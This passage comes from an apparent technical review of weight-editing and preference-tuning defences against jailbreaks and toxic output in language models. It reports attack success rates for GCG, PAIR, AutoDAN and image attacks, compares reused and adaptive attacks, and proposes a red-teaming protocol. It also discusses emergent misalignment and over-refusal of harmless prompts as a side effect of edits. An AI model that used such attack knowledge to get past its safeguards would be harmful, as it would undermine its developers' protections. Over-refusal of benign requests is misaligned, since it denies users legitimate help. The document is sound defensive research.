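Two earlier methods are also called editing, although they train part of the model by gradient descent. *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (2024) introduced DINM, which locates a "toxic region" in the model and tunes it, with a constraint to preserve general knowledge. The paper reports that an edit based on a single example can generalise to several unsafe categories, with a relatively minor loss of general ability.

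LED, or layer-specific editing, trains layers other than those where harmful content appears. In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) removed runs of consecutive layers from a model until it answered harmful requests it had previously refused. The layers whose removal most often had this effect were nearly all early ones, such as layers 4 to 6 in Llama-2-7B. This does not prove that refusal is located there, since the early layers also help a model understand the request.

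They then read the later embeddings as tokens while the model answered jailbreak prompts. For each layer, they divided the score of the harmful answer's token by the highest score of any token. If "Sure" scores 0.4 and "Sorry" scores 0.6, the ratio is 0.67. Layers with an average ratio above 0.5 became targets. In both models they edited, these were layers 29 to 31. LED trains the early layers, plus a few in the middle, until the target layers produce refusals. Zhao and colleagues leave the target layers' weights unchanged because they consider it impractical to remove all the harmful knowledge there.

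Training some middle layers, rather than only early ones, helps preserve the model's general ability. Mistral-7B's MT-Bench score fell from 7.26 to 6.64 after LED trained layers 2 to 9, but only to 7.08 when LED trained the same number of layers split between 2 to 6 and 13 to 15. Zhao and colleagues attribute the larger drop to the model refusing harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

### Turning a steering vector into an edit

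In *Steer2Edit*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) use steering vectors to calculate permanent changes to individual parts of the model. For each attention and feed-forward block, they average the block's output over responses that refuse and over responses that comply, then subtract the second average from the first. The result, v, points towards refusal.

Steer2Edit treats every attention head and every value vector as a separate component. If W is a component's weight matrix, the edit adds

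ΔW = s v̂ k̂ᵀ

where v̂ is v scaled to length 1, and k̂ is Wᵀv scaled to length 1. The factor v̂ restricts the change in output to the refusal direction. The factor k̂ makes the edit respond most to inputs for which the component already writes strongly along v, with either sign.

The strength s depends on g, the cosine similarity between v and the component's output for its average input:

s = sign(g) × max(|g| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α))

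A higher ρ weakens the whole edit, and a higher α restricts it to fewer components. With ρ = 0.5 and α = 0.4, a component with g = 0.5 gets a strength of 1, one with g = −0.35 gets −0.5, and one with g = 0.1 stays unchanged. The signs of s and k̂ combine so that, for the average input, the output always moves towards refusal, even for a component that used to push the other way.

The formula needs no gradient descent, but the edit can reduce the model's ability at other tasks. Sun and colleagues measured average accuracy on tests of mathematics, programming and common sense. It fell from 35.5% to 28.0% in Llama-2-7B-Chat, and from 51.8% to 35.7% in the 70-billion-parameter version. In a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it fell only from 76.6% to 76.0%. They chose their settings by how often the model refused on a validation set, so a developer who gave more weight to ability could probably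 preserve more of it.

They also measured over-refusal, using about 1,000 harmless prompts that safety-trained models often refuse. The original Llama-2-7B-Chat refused 60.1% of them, and the edited model refused 66.4%. At its strongest setting, steering raised the rate to 76.0% but still produced fewer refusals under attack than the edit did.

Sun and colleagues compared their method with AlphaEdit, which restricts an edit to directions that harmless inputs do not use. They applied AlphaEdit to the feed-forward block of one layer in Llama-2-7B-Chat, and the average refusal rate under attack barely rose, from 49.9% to 50.3%. They conclude that the restriction is too tight and that safety is spread over too many layers for an edit to one layer to work. EVA's results count against the second explanation, since EVA has a large effect on the same model and edits only two layers. How the values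 written into the weights are chosen may matter more. EVA searches for a value that produces a refusal, while the AlphaEdit test used the average activation from existing refusals, which may not cause one.

The methods also differ in which layers they change. LED trains mostly early layers, EVA edits layers 7 and 8 of Llama-2, and Steer2Edit's best safety settings mainly change a few attention heads in late layers. All three increase refusals, so a successful edit to particular layers does not show that the model normally produces its refusals there.

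### Carrying refusals into other languages

Models often refuse harmful requests less reliably in languages with little safety training data. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (Liang, Wang and Wang, 2026) reports that Llama-3.2-3B gave unsafe answers to 6 of 313 harmful requests in English and 110 of the same requests in Bengali. The paper's weight edit is meant to make harmful requests in other languages activate the model's safety neurons the way their English versions do.

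Safety neurons here are those whose activations differ clearly between harmful and harmless requests. The sets for different languages overlap only partly, and less for languages with little training data, so amplifying the English safety neurons helps some languages much more than others. The edit changes the weights that determine when a safety neuron activates, whereas EVA changes what the feed-forward block outputs.

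Let the rows of X_harm be the layer's inputs for harmful requests in the other language, and let D be the gap between the activations wanted, taken from English, and the current ones. The rows of X_safe come from harmless requests. Before any limit on its rank, the weight change is

Δ = (X_harmᵀX_harm + γX_safeᵀX_safe + εI)⁻¹ X_harmᵀD

where γ sets how strongly to protect harmless inputs and ε keeps the weights from changing too much. Apart from the ε term, this is EVA's formula with rows and columns exchanged, and with harmless requests in place of Wikipedia keys. A final SVD step limits the rank of the change. Liang and colleagues call the protection a null-space constraint, but it is a penalty, so harmless inputs can still change somewhat.

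After the edit, Llama-3.2-3B's unsafe answers fell from 110 to 65 in Bengali but rose from 39 to 46 in Hebrew. Llama-3.2-1B also gave slightly more unsafe answers in Hebrew, while all five Qwen models gave fewer in every language listed. The edit mostly preserved the models' abilities. Across the seven models, the largest loss on multilingual tests of mathematics and general knowledge was 2.5 percentage points.

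How well the edited model keeps its mathematical ability depends heavily on the examples used to compute the edit. When Liang and colleagues used two sets of anchor examples, Llama-3.2-1B scored 18.4% on the mathematics test, close to its original 18.6%. With only one set, it scored 11.0% or 0.1%, depending on which set they kept. The rank mattered much less, and any value from 4 to 512 gave similar results.

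### Running time and lost ability

Editing Vicuna-7B with EVA took 0.4 hours on one Nvidia A40 graphics card. Fine-tuning with low-rank adapters took 1.5 hours, circuit breakers (which train a model to disrupt its own harmful representations) took 1.0, and LED took 6.2. SafeDecoding, which adjusts token probabilities as the model writes, took 0.6 hours to prepare and made the model about 7% slower, whereas EVA does not slow the model.

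EVA is still much slower than a projection edit such as ProFS, which took seconds on a small model. Much of the difference probably comes from EVA's search for values, which takes 25 gradient steps for each of 200 harmful words, or 5,000 in total. EVA also needs a precomputed covariance matrix, so a developer working on a new model would first have to run the model on a large sample of ordinary text.

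The table gives MT-Bench scores from the EVA paper, out of 10.

| Model | Untreated | EVA | Adapters | Circuit breakers | LED | SafeDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 6.77 | 6.84 | 5.64 | 5.25 | 3.70 | 6.61 |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.89 | 6.31 | 6.90 | 6.05 | 5.80 | 6.17 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.93 | 7.35 | 7.54 | 5.98 | 7.09 | 7.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.79 | 7.44 | 8.14 | 7.21 | 7.29 | 8.05 |
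| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.82 | 8.48 | 8.39 | 7.91 | 7.87 | 8.32 |

EVA lowered the score in four of the five models, by 0.34 to 0.58 points. The gain of 0.07 on Vicuna is too small to mean much. Wang and colleagues describe the loss of ability as minimal, which is fair compared with circuit breakers and LED but not with adapters, which scored higher than EVA on three models. However, the adapters protected much less well against attacks. They also had a harder target, because the researchers trained them on a different refusal for each request, and EVA itself was less effective with that kind of target.

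The figures for LED may overstate how much it harms general performance. In their own tests, Zhao and colleagues found that LED reduced Llama-2-7B's MT-Bench score only from 6.55 to 6.48, while the EVA paper reports a drop of more than a point. Wang and colleagues wrote their own version of LED for the DELMAN paper because, they said, no official code was available, although the LED paper links to a repository. A flaw in their version could explain some of the gap, especially the collapse on Vicuna.

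EVA's effect on seven narrower tasks was mixed. Mistral-7B lost 5 points out of 100 on choosing replies in a dialogue and about 4 on answering questions about a passage, and its summaries also got worse. Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 had smaller losses. EVA's effect on mathematical reasoning remains unknown because the reported scores are unusable. The EVA paper gives the untreated Llama-2-7B an accuracy of 97.7% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but Sun and colleagues measured 24.1% for the same model, so the 97.7% can't be the share of problems solved.

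None of these tests is designed to detect over-refusal, the most likely side effect of linking particular words to a refusal. A general chat benchmark contains few questions with words such as "bomb" or "hack", so a model could refuse every such question with little effect on its score. A developer using EVA should write several harmless requests for each edited word, including some that don't ask for a definition, and compare refusals before and after the edit.

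## What jailbreak tests show for edited and tuned models

In their essay, Uppaal and colleagues argue that unsafe patterns stay latent in a tuned model and are easy to reactivate, while an edit can delete them. If so, edited models should resist jailbreaks better. The evidence is hard to combine because researchers have tested different edits with different attacks and different measures of success. None of the editing studies compares the attack success rates of an edit and DPO.

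### Why an edit might help, and why it might not

An attacker who can only write prompts can change a model's inputs but not its weights. This favours a projection edit over DPO, which leaves the toxic value vectors in place, where an unusual input could activate them. The edit's protection is incomplete because attention blocks and unedited layers can still rebuild what it removed. The evidence that behaviour suppressed by tuning returns easily is also indirect for prompt attacks, because Lee and colleagues restored GPT-2's toxicity by intervening on the model itself, not with a prompt.

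A jailbreak can succeed if the model starts with a word like "Sure" instead of "Sorry" and then gives useful help, even if it uses no toxic language. Suppose an edit removes a direction u along which the model would have written an amount 3. If an obscenity's output vector has a dot product of 2 with u, the edit lowers the obscenity's score by 6. If the dot products for "Sure" and "Sorry" are 0.10 and 0.05, the edit changes the gap between their scores by only 0.15. This example uses invented numbers and leaves out the final normalisation and any effects on later layers, but it shows why removing offensive vocabulary may hardly affect whether the model complies or refuses.

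Edits that write refusals, such as EVA, instead become less effective when an attack changes the keys of the harmful words. Wang and colleagues expect those keys to stay much the same however a request is disguised, yet they also explain jailbreaks as moving the activations of harmful concepts into a region the model treats as harmless. Both could be true if most of this shift happens after the early layers that are edited. Their plots don't show whether it does, because they compare keys across types of harm and datasets rather than with and without an attack.

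### Toxicity edits under attack

The main text of the ProFS paper reports no jailbreak test. In their essay, Uppaal and colleagues show a few replies in which edited models refuse harmful prompts, and others in which the models discuss the same subjects safely. These examples don't measure how often the edit fails.

Duan and colleagues tested GLOSS under two attacks, on base versions of Qwen3 with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They report that toxicity stayed low under both attacks and was substantially lower than in the undefended models. The largest model did best, and they suggest this is because its toxic subspace is more distinct.

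The test measures offensive wording, which is narrower than resistance to jailbreaks. The prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts and the scores from Detoxify, which rates wording, not compliance, and the base models had no refusals to bypass. The results are evidence that prompts built by an attacker do not easily bring back the offensive wording that GLOSS removes. This is useful to a developer worried about abusive output, but it provides little evidence about dangerous assistance.

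Duan and colleagues go further and argue that the edit disrupts the search such attacks use to find prompts, so it should work however sophisticated the prompt is. Testing that would require attacks generated against the edited model, but they don't say in their description of the set-up which version the attacks targeted. The results are also hard to compare with EVA's because both papers list an attack called AutoDAN but cite different methods, one based on gradients and the other on a genetic algorithm.

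### Steer2Edit and the meaning of a refusal rate

Sun and colleagues tested refusals directly by applying two attacks to harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard set. The attacks were GCG, an older gradient-based method, and ADV-LLM, a stronger one that uses a language model trained for the purpose. The table gives the percentage of attacked requests that each model refused before and after the edit. DREAM-7B is a diffusion language model, which writes by gradually filling in a masked passage instead of producing one token after another.

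| Model | GCG, before | GCG, after | ADV-LLM, before | ADV-LLM, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 70.0 | 95.1 | 29.8 | 81.2 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 98.5 | 99.9 | 34.7 | 94.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 99.0 | 98.1 | 48.8 | 98.3 |
| DREAM-7B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 3.0 | 76.0 |

The ADV-LLM columns are the most informative, because three of the four models already refused nearly everything under GCG before the edit. Under ADV-LLM, the edit has a large effect on every model. The loss of accuracy on other tasks ranges from almost none in Qwen2.5-VL to severe in DREAM, whose average accuracy fell from 33.8% to 18.8% on general tests and from 15.2% to 0.6% on school mathematics.

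Editing also added refusals more selectively than steering did. When Sun and colleagues set the steering strength so that Llama-2-7B-Chat refused about 66% of a set of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts, the steered model refused 60.5% of harmful requests presented with jailbreak attacks. The edited model refused about the same share of the harmless prompts but 88.1% of the harmful requests. However, even the unedited model refused most of these harmless prompts, so the comparison is between two very cautious models.

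Methods that steer only selected parts of the model came closer. The best of these, AUSteer, reached 87.5% average refusal on Llama-2-7B-Chat, but its accuracy on general tests was 16.0%, compared with 28.0% for the edited model. At a milder setting, it reached 77.2% refusal with 30.2% accuracy. A developer could reasonably prefer either the milder version or the edited model, depending on how much general ability matters.

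An answer that isn't a refusal may still be useless to an attacker, so a low refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean a high attack success rate. In one variant of the method, which made small changes to every component, Llama-2-7B-Chat refused only 0.05% of attacked requests. Its accuracy on general tests also fell to 6.3%, so many of its answers were probably nonsense rather than harmful help. Sorting answers into refusals, harmful help and neither would separate these cases.

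Sun and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the same safe responses they used to compute the edit. Full fine-tuning increased refusals but often caused over-refusal and a sharp loss of ability, while rank-1 adapters had almost no effect. These results are weak evidence against tuning in general, because the training sets were deliberately small, the adapters had the lowest possible rank, and neither baseline learned from preference pairs. Sun and colleagues also do not describe either attack as adaptive.

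### EVA under reused and adaptive attacks

Wang and colleagues ran the most informative jailbreak test of an edit. They attacked five chat models with requests from four datasets, using GCG, PAIR, and the genetic-algorithm version of AutoDAN. In PAIR, another language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt. They first reused attacks generated against the unedited models, then generated new ones against the edited models. They used a HarmBench classifier to determine whether each answer was harmful.

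The first three numeric columns of the table show the attack success rate averaged over all 12 combinations of attack and dataset. The last column is calculated from the individual results by taking the highest success rate on each dataset, whether the attack was reused or adaptive, and averaging over the four datasets.

| Model | Unedited | Edited, reused attacks | Edited, adaptive attacks | Edited, best attack per dataset |
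|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 0.821 | 0.068 | 0.112 | 0.158 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.863 | 0.089 | 0.122 | 0.198 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.634 | 0.012 | 0.113 | 0.150 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.314 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.232 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.003 |

EVA makes these attacks much less successful. Even with adaptive attacks, the average success rate in the three weaker models is 82% to 86% lower than before the edit. EVA did no better on HarmBench than on the other datasets, even though it chose its harmful words from HarmBench requests. With reused attacks, the edited Vicuna answered 8.3% of HarmBench requests and an average of 6.2% on the other three datasets.

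Reused attacks can make a model look safer than it is. Under these attacks, the edited Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 seem almost equally safe, with success rates of 1.2% and 0.3%. With adaptive attacks, Qwen2.5's rate is more than nine times as high, while Llama-3.1's barely changes. The rise in Qwen2.5 comes mainly from GCG and AutoDAN, the two attacks that search automatically for a prompt. Their average success rates rose from almost zero to 13% and 15%, respectively, while PAIR's rose from about 3% to 6%. This may be because the search attacks fit their prompts closely to one model, so editing the weights stops the old prompts from working even where the underlying weakness remains.

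Wang and colleagues found a similar result when they used images to attack LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that reads both images and text. Images optimised before the edit succeeded 63.5% of the time on the original model and never on the edited one. New images optimised against the edited model succeeded 12.5% of the time, so a success rate of zero on reused attacks does not mean that the vulnerability has gone.

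The adaptive averages probably still understate the risk. On one dataset, GCG's success against the edited Mistral fell from 14% with reused attacks to 3% with adaptive ones. The adaptive search must have missed prompts that were already known to work, which a real attacker could use. An attacker can also try several methods and needs only one to succeed. The last column of the table partly accounts for this, but it gives only a minimum because different attacks may succeed on different requests. The highest single success rate was AutoDAN's 28% against Mistral.

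### Attacks that change the form of the request

EVA's image experiments also test the prediction that an edit tied to certain inputs weakens when harmful content comes in another form. Wang and colleagues compared the full method, which edits keys for both harmful words and image tokens, with a version that edits only word keys.

Attacks that combine a harmful picture with text written in the image succeeded against LLaVA 37% of the time before editing, 33% with the text-only edit and 13% with the full edit. On Qwen2.5-VL, the rates were 51%, 22% and 0%. The text-only edit helps against image attacks, but much less reliably than against text attacks.

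Wang and colleagues then computed edits from images that contained only written text. On Qwen2.5-VL, this reduced the success rate of written-text attacks from 40% to zero, but that of combined attacks only from 51% to 40%. An edit computed from pictures without text nearly eliminated attacks through pictures but left written-text attacks with an 18% success rate. They present this as precision, which is fair, since an edit that responds only to its target should do less damage elsewhere. But it may also leave the model vulnerable to any form of attack missing from the editing data.

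The equivalent risk in text is a request that describes something harmful without naming it, uses another language, or spreads the meaning over several messages. The four text datasets don't test these cases separately, so EVA's low averages may not apply to them. The choice of editing words also matters, though less. In Llama-2-7B, GCG's average success rate was 0.25% when GPT-4o selected the words and 1.75% when the model did.

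### What the EVA comparison leaves out

The comparison with other defences covers only reused attacks. On Vicuna, the average success rate was 23.2% with low-rank adapters, 10.7% with SafeDecoding, 8.8% with LED, 7.3% with circuit breakers and 6.7% with EVA. EVA's rate was only 0.6 percentage points lower than that of circuit breakers, and it rose by 4.4 points under adaptive attacks. Without adaptive tests of the other methods, nobody can say which of the top three is the most robust.

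The list does not include DPO. The adapters roughly show what ordinary supervised fine-tuning achieves, but they were trained to imitate refusals rather than to prefer them to harmful answers. The unedited models are not a substitute for DPO either. Developers had already preference-tuned some of them, but that tuning covered many goals, whereas EVA directly targets this kind of harmful request.

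The gap between editing and tuning nearly disappears in the paper's comparison with VLGuard, a tuning method built for the task, which fine-tunes image-reading models on safety examples. Averaged over the 18 attack tests on LLaVA, attacks succeeded 2.1% of the time against VLGuard and 1.7% against EVA. On InternVL3.5-8B, the overall averages were 1.8% and 0.9%, respectively. EVA used far less data, with 200 examples to VLGuard's 2,977, but the safety results hardly suggest that tuning is inherently fragile.

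The adaptive attacks also kept the settings that Wang and colleagues had used against the unedited models. An attack that runs for a fixed number of steps may fail because the model is robust or because the search stopped too soon. Running the attacks for longer would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper reports results for only one step limit. The near-zero rates for the Llama models are encouraging, but they show resistance only to these attacks at these settings.

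None of the three editing papers with attack results tests an attacker who works towards a harmful request over several turns, so we also know little about how well edits hold up in conversations. PAIR makes repeated attempts, but each one is a new prompt, so the model's earlier answers can't gradually lead it to comply. Only Sun and colleagues used a benchmark for over-refusal, so some of the resistance measured for EVA and GLOSS could come from a general tendency to refuse or evade requests, including harmless ones.

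### What improved preference tuning achieves

Some researchers have also adapted DPO to resist jailbreaks. In *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) argue that tuned models fail because they refuse by recognising surface patterns instead of reasoning about harm. To test this, they switched off the attention heads in the first 11 layers whose activations best predicted whether an answer to a reasoning question was true. Probes for reasoning then did no better than chance, while probes for safety stayed close to 100% accurate. This shows that a model can separate safe from unsafe text without those heads, but not how it decides to refuse.

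Their remedy has two stages. They first train the model to write out its reasoning before it answers, using both safety questions and general ones. The model then generates several responses to each harmful prompt, and another language model scores the harmfulness of the reasoning, the final answer and the whole response. Pairs with a large enough difference in the overall score become preference pairs. Ordinary DPO would treat each response as one block of text, but Alignment-Weighted DPO calculates a separate DPO loss for each part:

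L = w_reasoning × L_reasoning + w_answer × L_answer

The weights depend on where the two responses differ. If their reasoning differs by 1 point of harmfulness and their answers by 3, the weights are 0.25 and 0.75, so most of the training signal goes to the answer. The method targets cases where sound reasoning leads to an unsafe answer, or the reverse. These made up about 15% of the failures after the first stage.

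The researchers tested the models on SorryBench, which presents harmful requests from 44 categories in their plain form and in 20 altered forms. The altered forms use different writing styles, persuasion, encodings and other languages. The table gives the average success rate over all 21 forms, in per cent.

| Model | Base model | Reasoning-based safety training | DPO | Alignment-Weighted DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
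| Llama-2-7B | 41.3 | 7.6 | 9.1 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.7 | 7.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.0 | 5.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 41.4 | 6.6 | 3.8 | 0.9 |

Ordinary DPO already limited attacks to a success rate of about 1% in two of the four models. It was weakest against attacks in other languages, which still succeeded 26.4% of the time on Llama-2 and 13.4% on Mistral. Alignment-Weighted DPO reduced these rates to 4.1% and 1.7%. Part of the difference may come from the reasoning stage, because the ordinary DPO models started from safety training without written reasoning. Hu and colleagues compared the two losses on the same data for Llama-3.1-8B and report that the weighted version was better on both safety and ability.

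They also say that ordinary DPO can reduce general ability, citing Mistral's fall from 48.3% to 41.5%. That example is doubtful because the average and spread reported for Mistral after DPO (41.45% and 12.55%) are identical to those for Llama-2, so one pair is probably a copying error. In the two newer Llama models, ordinary DPO reduced general ability by between 1 and 3 points compared with the safety training that preceded it.

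The learning rate has to be chosen carefully, like the number of directions in a projection edit. At the chosen rate, attacks on Llama-3.2-3B succeeded 0.6% of the time and its general score was 48.5%. At five times that rate, attacks succeeded 6.9% of the time and the general score fell to 26.1%. At half the chosen rate, the model was slightly less safe but more capable, with an attack success rate of 1.9% and a general score of 50.7%.

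On the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, STAIR-DPO-3, which repeats supervised training and DPO over three rounds, did better than the weighted method. It allowed 1.3% of attacks to succeed, compared with 2.9% for the weighted method, and scored 71.3% on general ability, compared with 65.3%. Hu and colleagues point out that STAIR-DPO-3 also takes far more resources to train.

These rates aren't comparable with EVA's, even though they look lower, because the tests differ. SorryBench uses fixed rewordings that don't adapt to the model's defences, and some hardly challenge it. Encoded requests succeeded against the base models only 0.3% to 4.1% of the time, perhaps because the models couldn't decode them. EVA faced attacks that succeeded more than 80% of the time against two of its unedited models. Hu and colleagues tried one targeted test, which made the model skip its written reasoning,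 and report that it stayed safe. Searching for the most effective prompt against each tuned model would be a harder test.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, look for weaknesses in the preference pairs instead. They measure how closely a model connects a response y to its prompt x by the mutual information:

I(x, y) = H(y) − H(y|x)

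H(y) is the model's average uncertainty about each token without the prompt, and H(y|x) is its uncertainty with the prompt. If these are 2.5 and 1.0, the mutual information is their difference, 1.5. In many pairs, the mutual information was much higher for one response than for the other. For unsafe prompts, it tended to be higher for the preferred, safe response.

To see whether this imbalance matters, they split 20,000 pairs into a more balanced half and a less balanced half and ran ordinary DPO on each. The less balanced half gave larger margins between preferred and rejected responses but less safe models, another case in which a better training metric accompanied worse behaviour. For Mistral-7B, the model trained on the more balanced half did better by 1.28 percentage points on StrongReject, which grades answers to harmful requests, and by 4 points on XSTest, which includes harmless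 requests that look harmful. These differences are small, however, and the two halves may differ in other ways, such as response length.

Balanced DPO keeps all the pairs but changes the weight of each response in the loss. The log-ratio of the preferred response gets the weight

λ_w = 2I(x, y_l)^α / (I(x, y_w)^α + I(x, y_l)^α)

where α controls the strength of the correction. If the mutual information is 1.5 for the preferred response and 0.5 for the rejected one, and α is 1, the preferred response's weight is 0.5 instead of the usual 1. The rejected response gets more weight to compensate. Zhao and colleagues report an 8.01% improvement in safety on StrongReject over baseline methods for Qwen-2-7B-Instruct. The gain suggests that some failures of DPO come from how it uses its data, and a better loss can reduce them without an edit.

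These results don't show that either editing or tuning is better in general. EVA greatly reduces successful jailbreaks with little data and holds up fairly well under adaptive attack, while the best tuned models do very well against a wide range of fixed attacks. Neither method protects a model from someone who has its weights, because that person can alter both kinds of safeguard.

### How to test an edited model

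A team assessing an edited model can close most of these gaps by planning the comparison before seeing any results. The following protocol applies to both projection edits and edits that write refusals.

1. Compare the original model, the edited model and a DPO model tuned from the same original. Choose settings at which the edited and tuned models lose about the same amount of general ability, so that neither looks safer only because it is more damaged. For a projection edit, add a control with other strong directions removed.

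2. Set aside harmful requests that played no part in the edit. For an edit based on words, a new sentence containing an old word is not enough. The set should include harmful words that were not on the list, descriptions that avoid naming the harmful thing, and requests in other languages. About 300 requests is a sensible minimum, because even if no attack succeeds, the true rate could still be about 1%.

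3. Sort every answer into refusal, harmful help or neither. A toxicity classifier can't do this. An automatic judge can make the first pass, but people should read every answer it flags as harmful and a random sample of the others.

4. Start with plain requests and fixed rewordings, then reuse attacks that worked on the original model. Next, generate new attacks against each version separately, including the DPO model, and test conversations of several turns. An attack that fails on the original model is too weak to say anything about the edit.

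5. Give every version the same attack budget, then double it until the success rate stops rising. If the rate is still rising when the team runs out of time, report it as a minimum. The settings also need adjusting for each version, because those that suited the original model may not suit the edited one.

6. Report the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded, alongside the rate for each attack. To compare two models, count the requests on which only one of them failed. Suppose attacks broke only the edited model on 20 requests and only the DPO model on 8. If the two were equally robust, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 4% of the time.

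7. Measure over-refusal on harmless requests, with several for each edited word. Some should use the same role-play, unusual formatting or languages as the attacks. Otherwise a model that refuses anything odd-looking will seem robust.

8. Investigate the failures. For an edit based on words, compare the harmful word's key under attack with the key used in the edit. If they differ greatly, computing the edit from more varied examples may help. If they are similar and the model still complied, the later layers probably overrode the refusal, and adding more words is unlikely to fix it.

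9. Repeat the main tests after any further fine-tuning, compression of the weights or change to the standard instructions that accompany each prompt. Any of these can shift the embeddings on which the edit depends.

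## Combining tuning and editing

Preference tuning and editing both change a model's weights, so a developer can use both on the same model. The edit can come before or after tuning, and the order matters. The developer can instead intervene on the embeddings during training. Preference pairs can also help identify what an edit should change.

### Tuning first, then editing

The simplest combination is to finish preference tuning, compute an edit from the tuned model and apply it once. Suppose tuning adds a change Δ to a value matrix W, and P projects onto the toxic subspace. Editing afterwards gives

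(I − P)(W + Δ) = (I − P)W + (I − P)Δ

Editing first and then making the same tuning change gives (I − P)W + Δ. This differs from editing last by PΔ, the part of the tuning change that lies in the toxic subspace. For example, if a value vector is (1, 3), with toxicity as the second coordinate, and tuning adds (0.1, −0.5), then editing last gives (1.1, 0). Editing first gives (1.1, −0.5), which pushes against toxicity. In practice the tuning change would differ between the two orders, because the edited model starts from different probabilities.

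Editing after DPO guarantees that the edited blocks write nothing into the removed directions, but it also undoes some of DPO's effect. Yang and colleagues found that DPO works partly by strengthening neurons that push against toxicity, and a projection deletes their contribution too, so the combined reduction in toxicity is probably smaller than the sum of the two separate reductions.

If the edit comes first, the developer also has to choose a reference model for DPO. Using the edited model discourages training from drifting away from the edit, while using the unedited model anchors training to the toxic original.

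The published comparisons of ProFS and GLOSS with DPO apply each method to a separate copy of the model, so they don't test editing a model before or after DPO. The closest result is that ProFS lowered toxicity in Mistral-SFT, which had already undergone supervised fine-tuning.

EVA provides more evidence because Wang and colleagues designed it to edit models that developers have already aligned, and to edit them again as new weaknesses appear. Meta had tuned Llama-2-Chat with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and Llama-3.1-Instruct with DPO, and Alibaba had tuned Qwen2.5-Instruct with both DPO and reinforcement learning. Editing added a lot to preference tuning in these three models, greatly reducing the success of even adaptive attacks.

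However, preference tuning a model before editing it did not ensure a more robust result. Under adaptive attacks, the edited Qwen2.5 did no better than the edited Vicuna, whose developers had used only supervised training on conversations. Wang and colleagues did not edit the underlying base models, so they can't separate the effect of the edit from that of the earlier tuning.

### Adding or removing a direction during training

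Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. One proposed defence is preventative steering, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2025 in their work on persona vectors. A persona vector is a direction in embedding space that represents a character trait. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), software can extract one from only a plain-language description of the trait.

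Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested the method independently. They had a model answer the same questions under instructions to be evil and under instructions to be helpful, and kept the cases where a judge confirmed that the instructions had worked. The difference between the average embeddings of the two sets of answers is the evil vector e. During fine-tuning, they replaced the embedding h at one layer with

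h + αe

where α sets the strength. They added the vector only during training.

Pushing a model towards evil during fine-tuning can keep it from becoming evil. Suppose the training examples fit best when the embedding has an extra 3 units along e. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they produce those 3 units. If the added vector already supplies them, fine-tuning doesn't push the weights in that direction, and the trait disappears when the developer removes the vector. If the vector supplies 5 units, fine-tuning changes the weights to produce −2, and the finished model leans away from the trait.

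Concept ablation fine-tuning, also from 2025, removes a direction during training instead. It replaces the embedding h with h − (u · h)u, where u is the unwanted direction scaled to length 1. The loss no longer depends on how much of u the embedding contains, so its gradient with respect to h has no component along u. In plain gradient descent, the matrix that writes into the embedding just before this point therefore keeps its original output along u. After training, the developer stops making this replacement, and the model uses the direction much as it did before. Both methods depend on having found the right direction, because training can use another one if the model can represent the trait along it.

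Preventative steering worked very well in supervised fine-tuning. Kaczér and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four sets of subtly harmful answers, about code, law, medicine and security. After ordinary fine-tuning on the medical set, 19.8% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with 0.2% with preventative steering. Across the four sets, preventative steering reduced misalignment by an average of 96.6%.

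The vector also interfered with learning the narrow task. The model gave harmful answers to 51.7% of held-out medical questions after ordinary training, but to 29.7% with the vector. On legal questions the figures were 22.7% and 3.9%. Kaczér and colleagues count this as a drawback, because a company that offers fine-tuning wants customers' models to learn what is in their data, though a developer may welcome it when the data are harmful. Learning harmless tasks did not suffer in the same way. The score on questions in Faroese, a language the original model could not handle, was 48.8% with the vector and 41.6% without it.

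Preventative steering failed under reinforcement learning. Without it, training raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics from 66.3% to 90.7%. With the evil vector at a strength of 1, accuracy was 66.0% after training, and at a strength of 5 it fell to 38.3%. This is probably because the model writes its own training answers in reinforcement learning. If the vector spoils those answers, few earn a reward and the model has little to learn from. DPO on fixed pairs is closer to supervised training in this respect, so preventative steering might work with it, but Kaczér and colleagues did not test that combination.

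Simpler methods may do nearly as well. Inoculation prompting puts the unwanted trait in the instructions during training instead of in the embeddings, and *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that frontier deployments already use it. In tests by Kaczér and colleagues, it did not harm reinforcement learning, but it only halved misalignment after the medical training. Their preferred defence changes only the training data, mixing in 5% of ordinary examples, chosen because misaligned models predict them much worse than aligned models do. This reduced misalignment by 94.3% on average and left the narrow tasks intact.

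### Learning a direction from preference pairs

ProFS finds directions by comparing embeddings, whereas a preference loss can search for a direction by its effect on the output. *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024) introduced a method of this kind, bi-directional preference optimisation (BiPO). It freezes the model and trains a single vector v, which it adds to the embeddings at one layer. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) defines the terms of the loss, which in the notation used for DPO is

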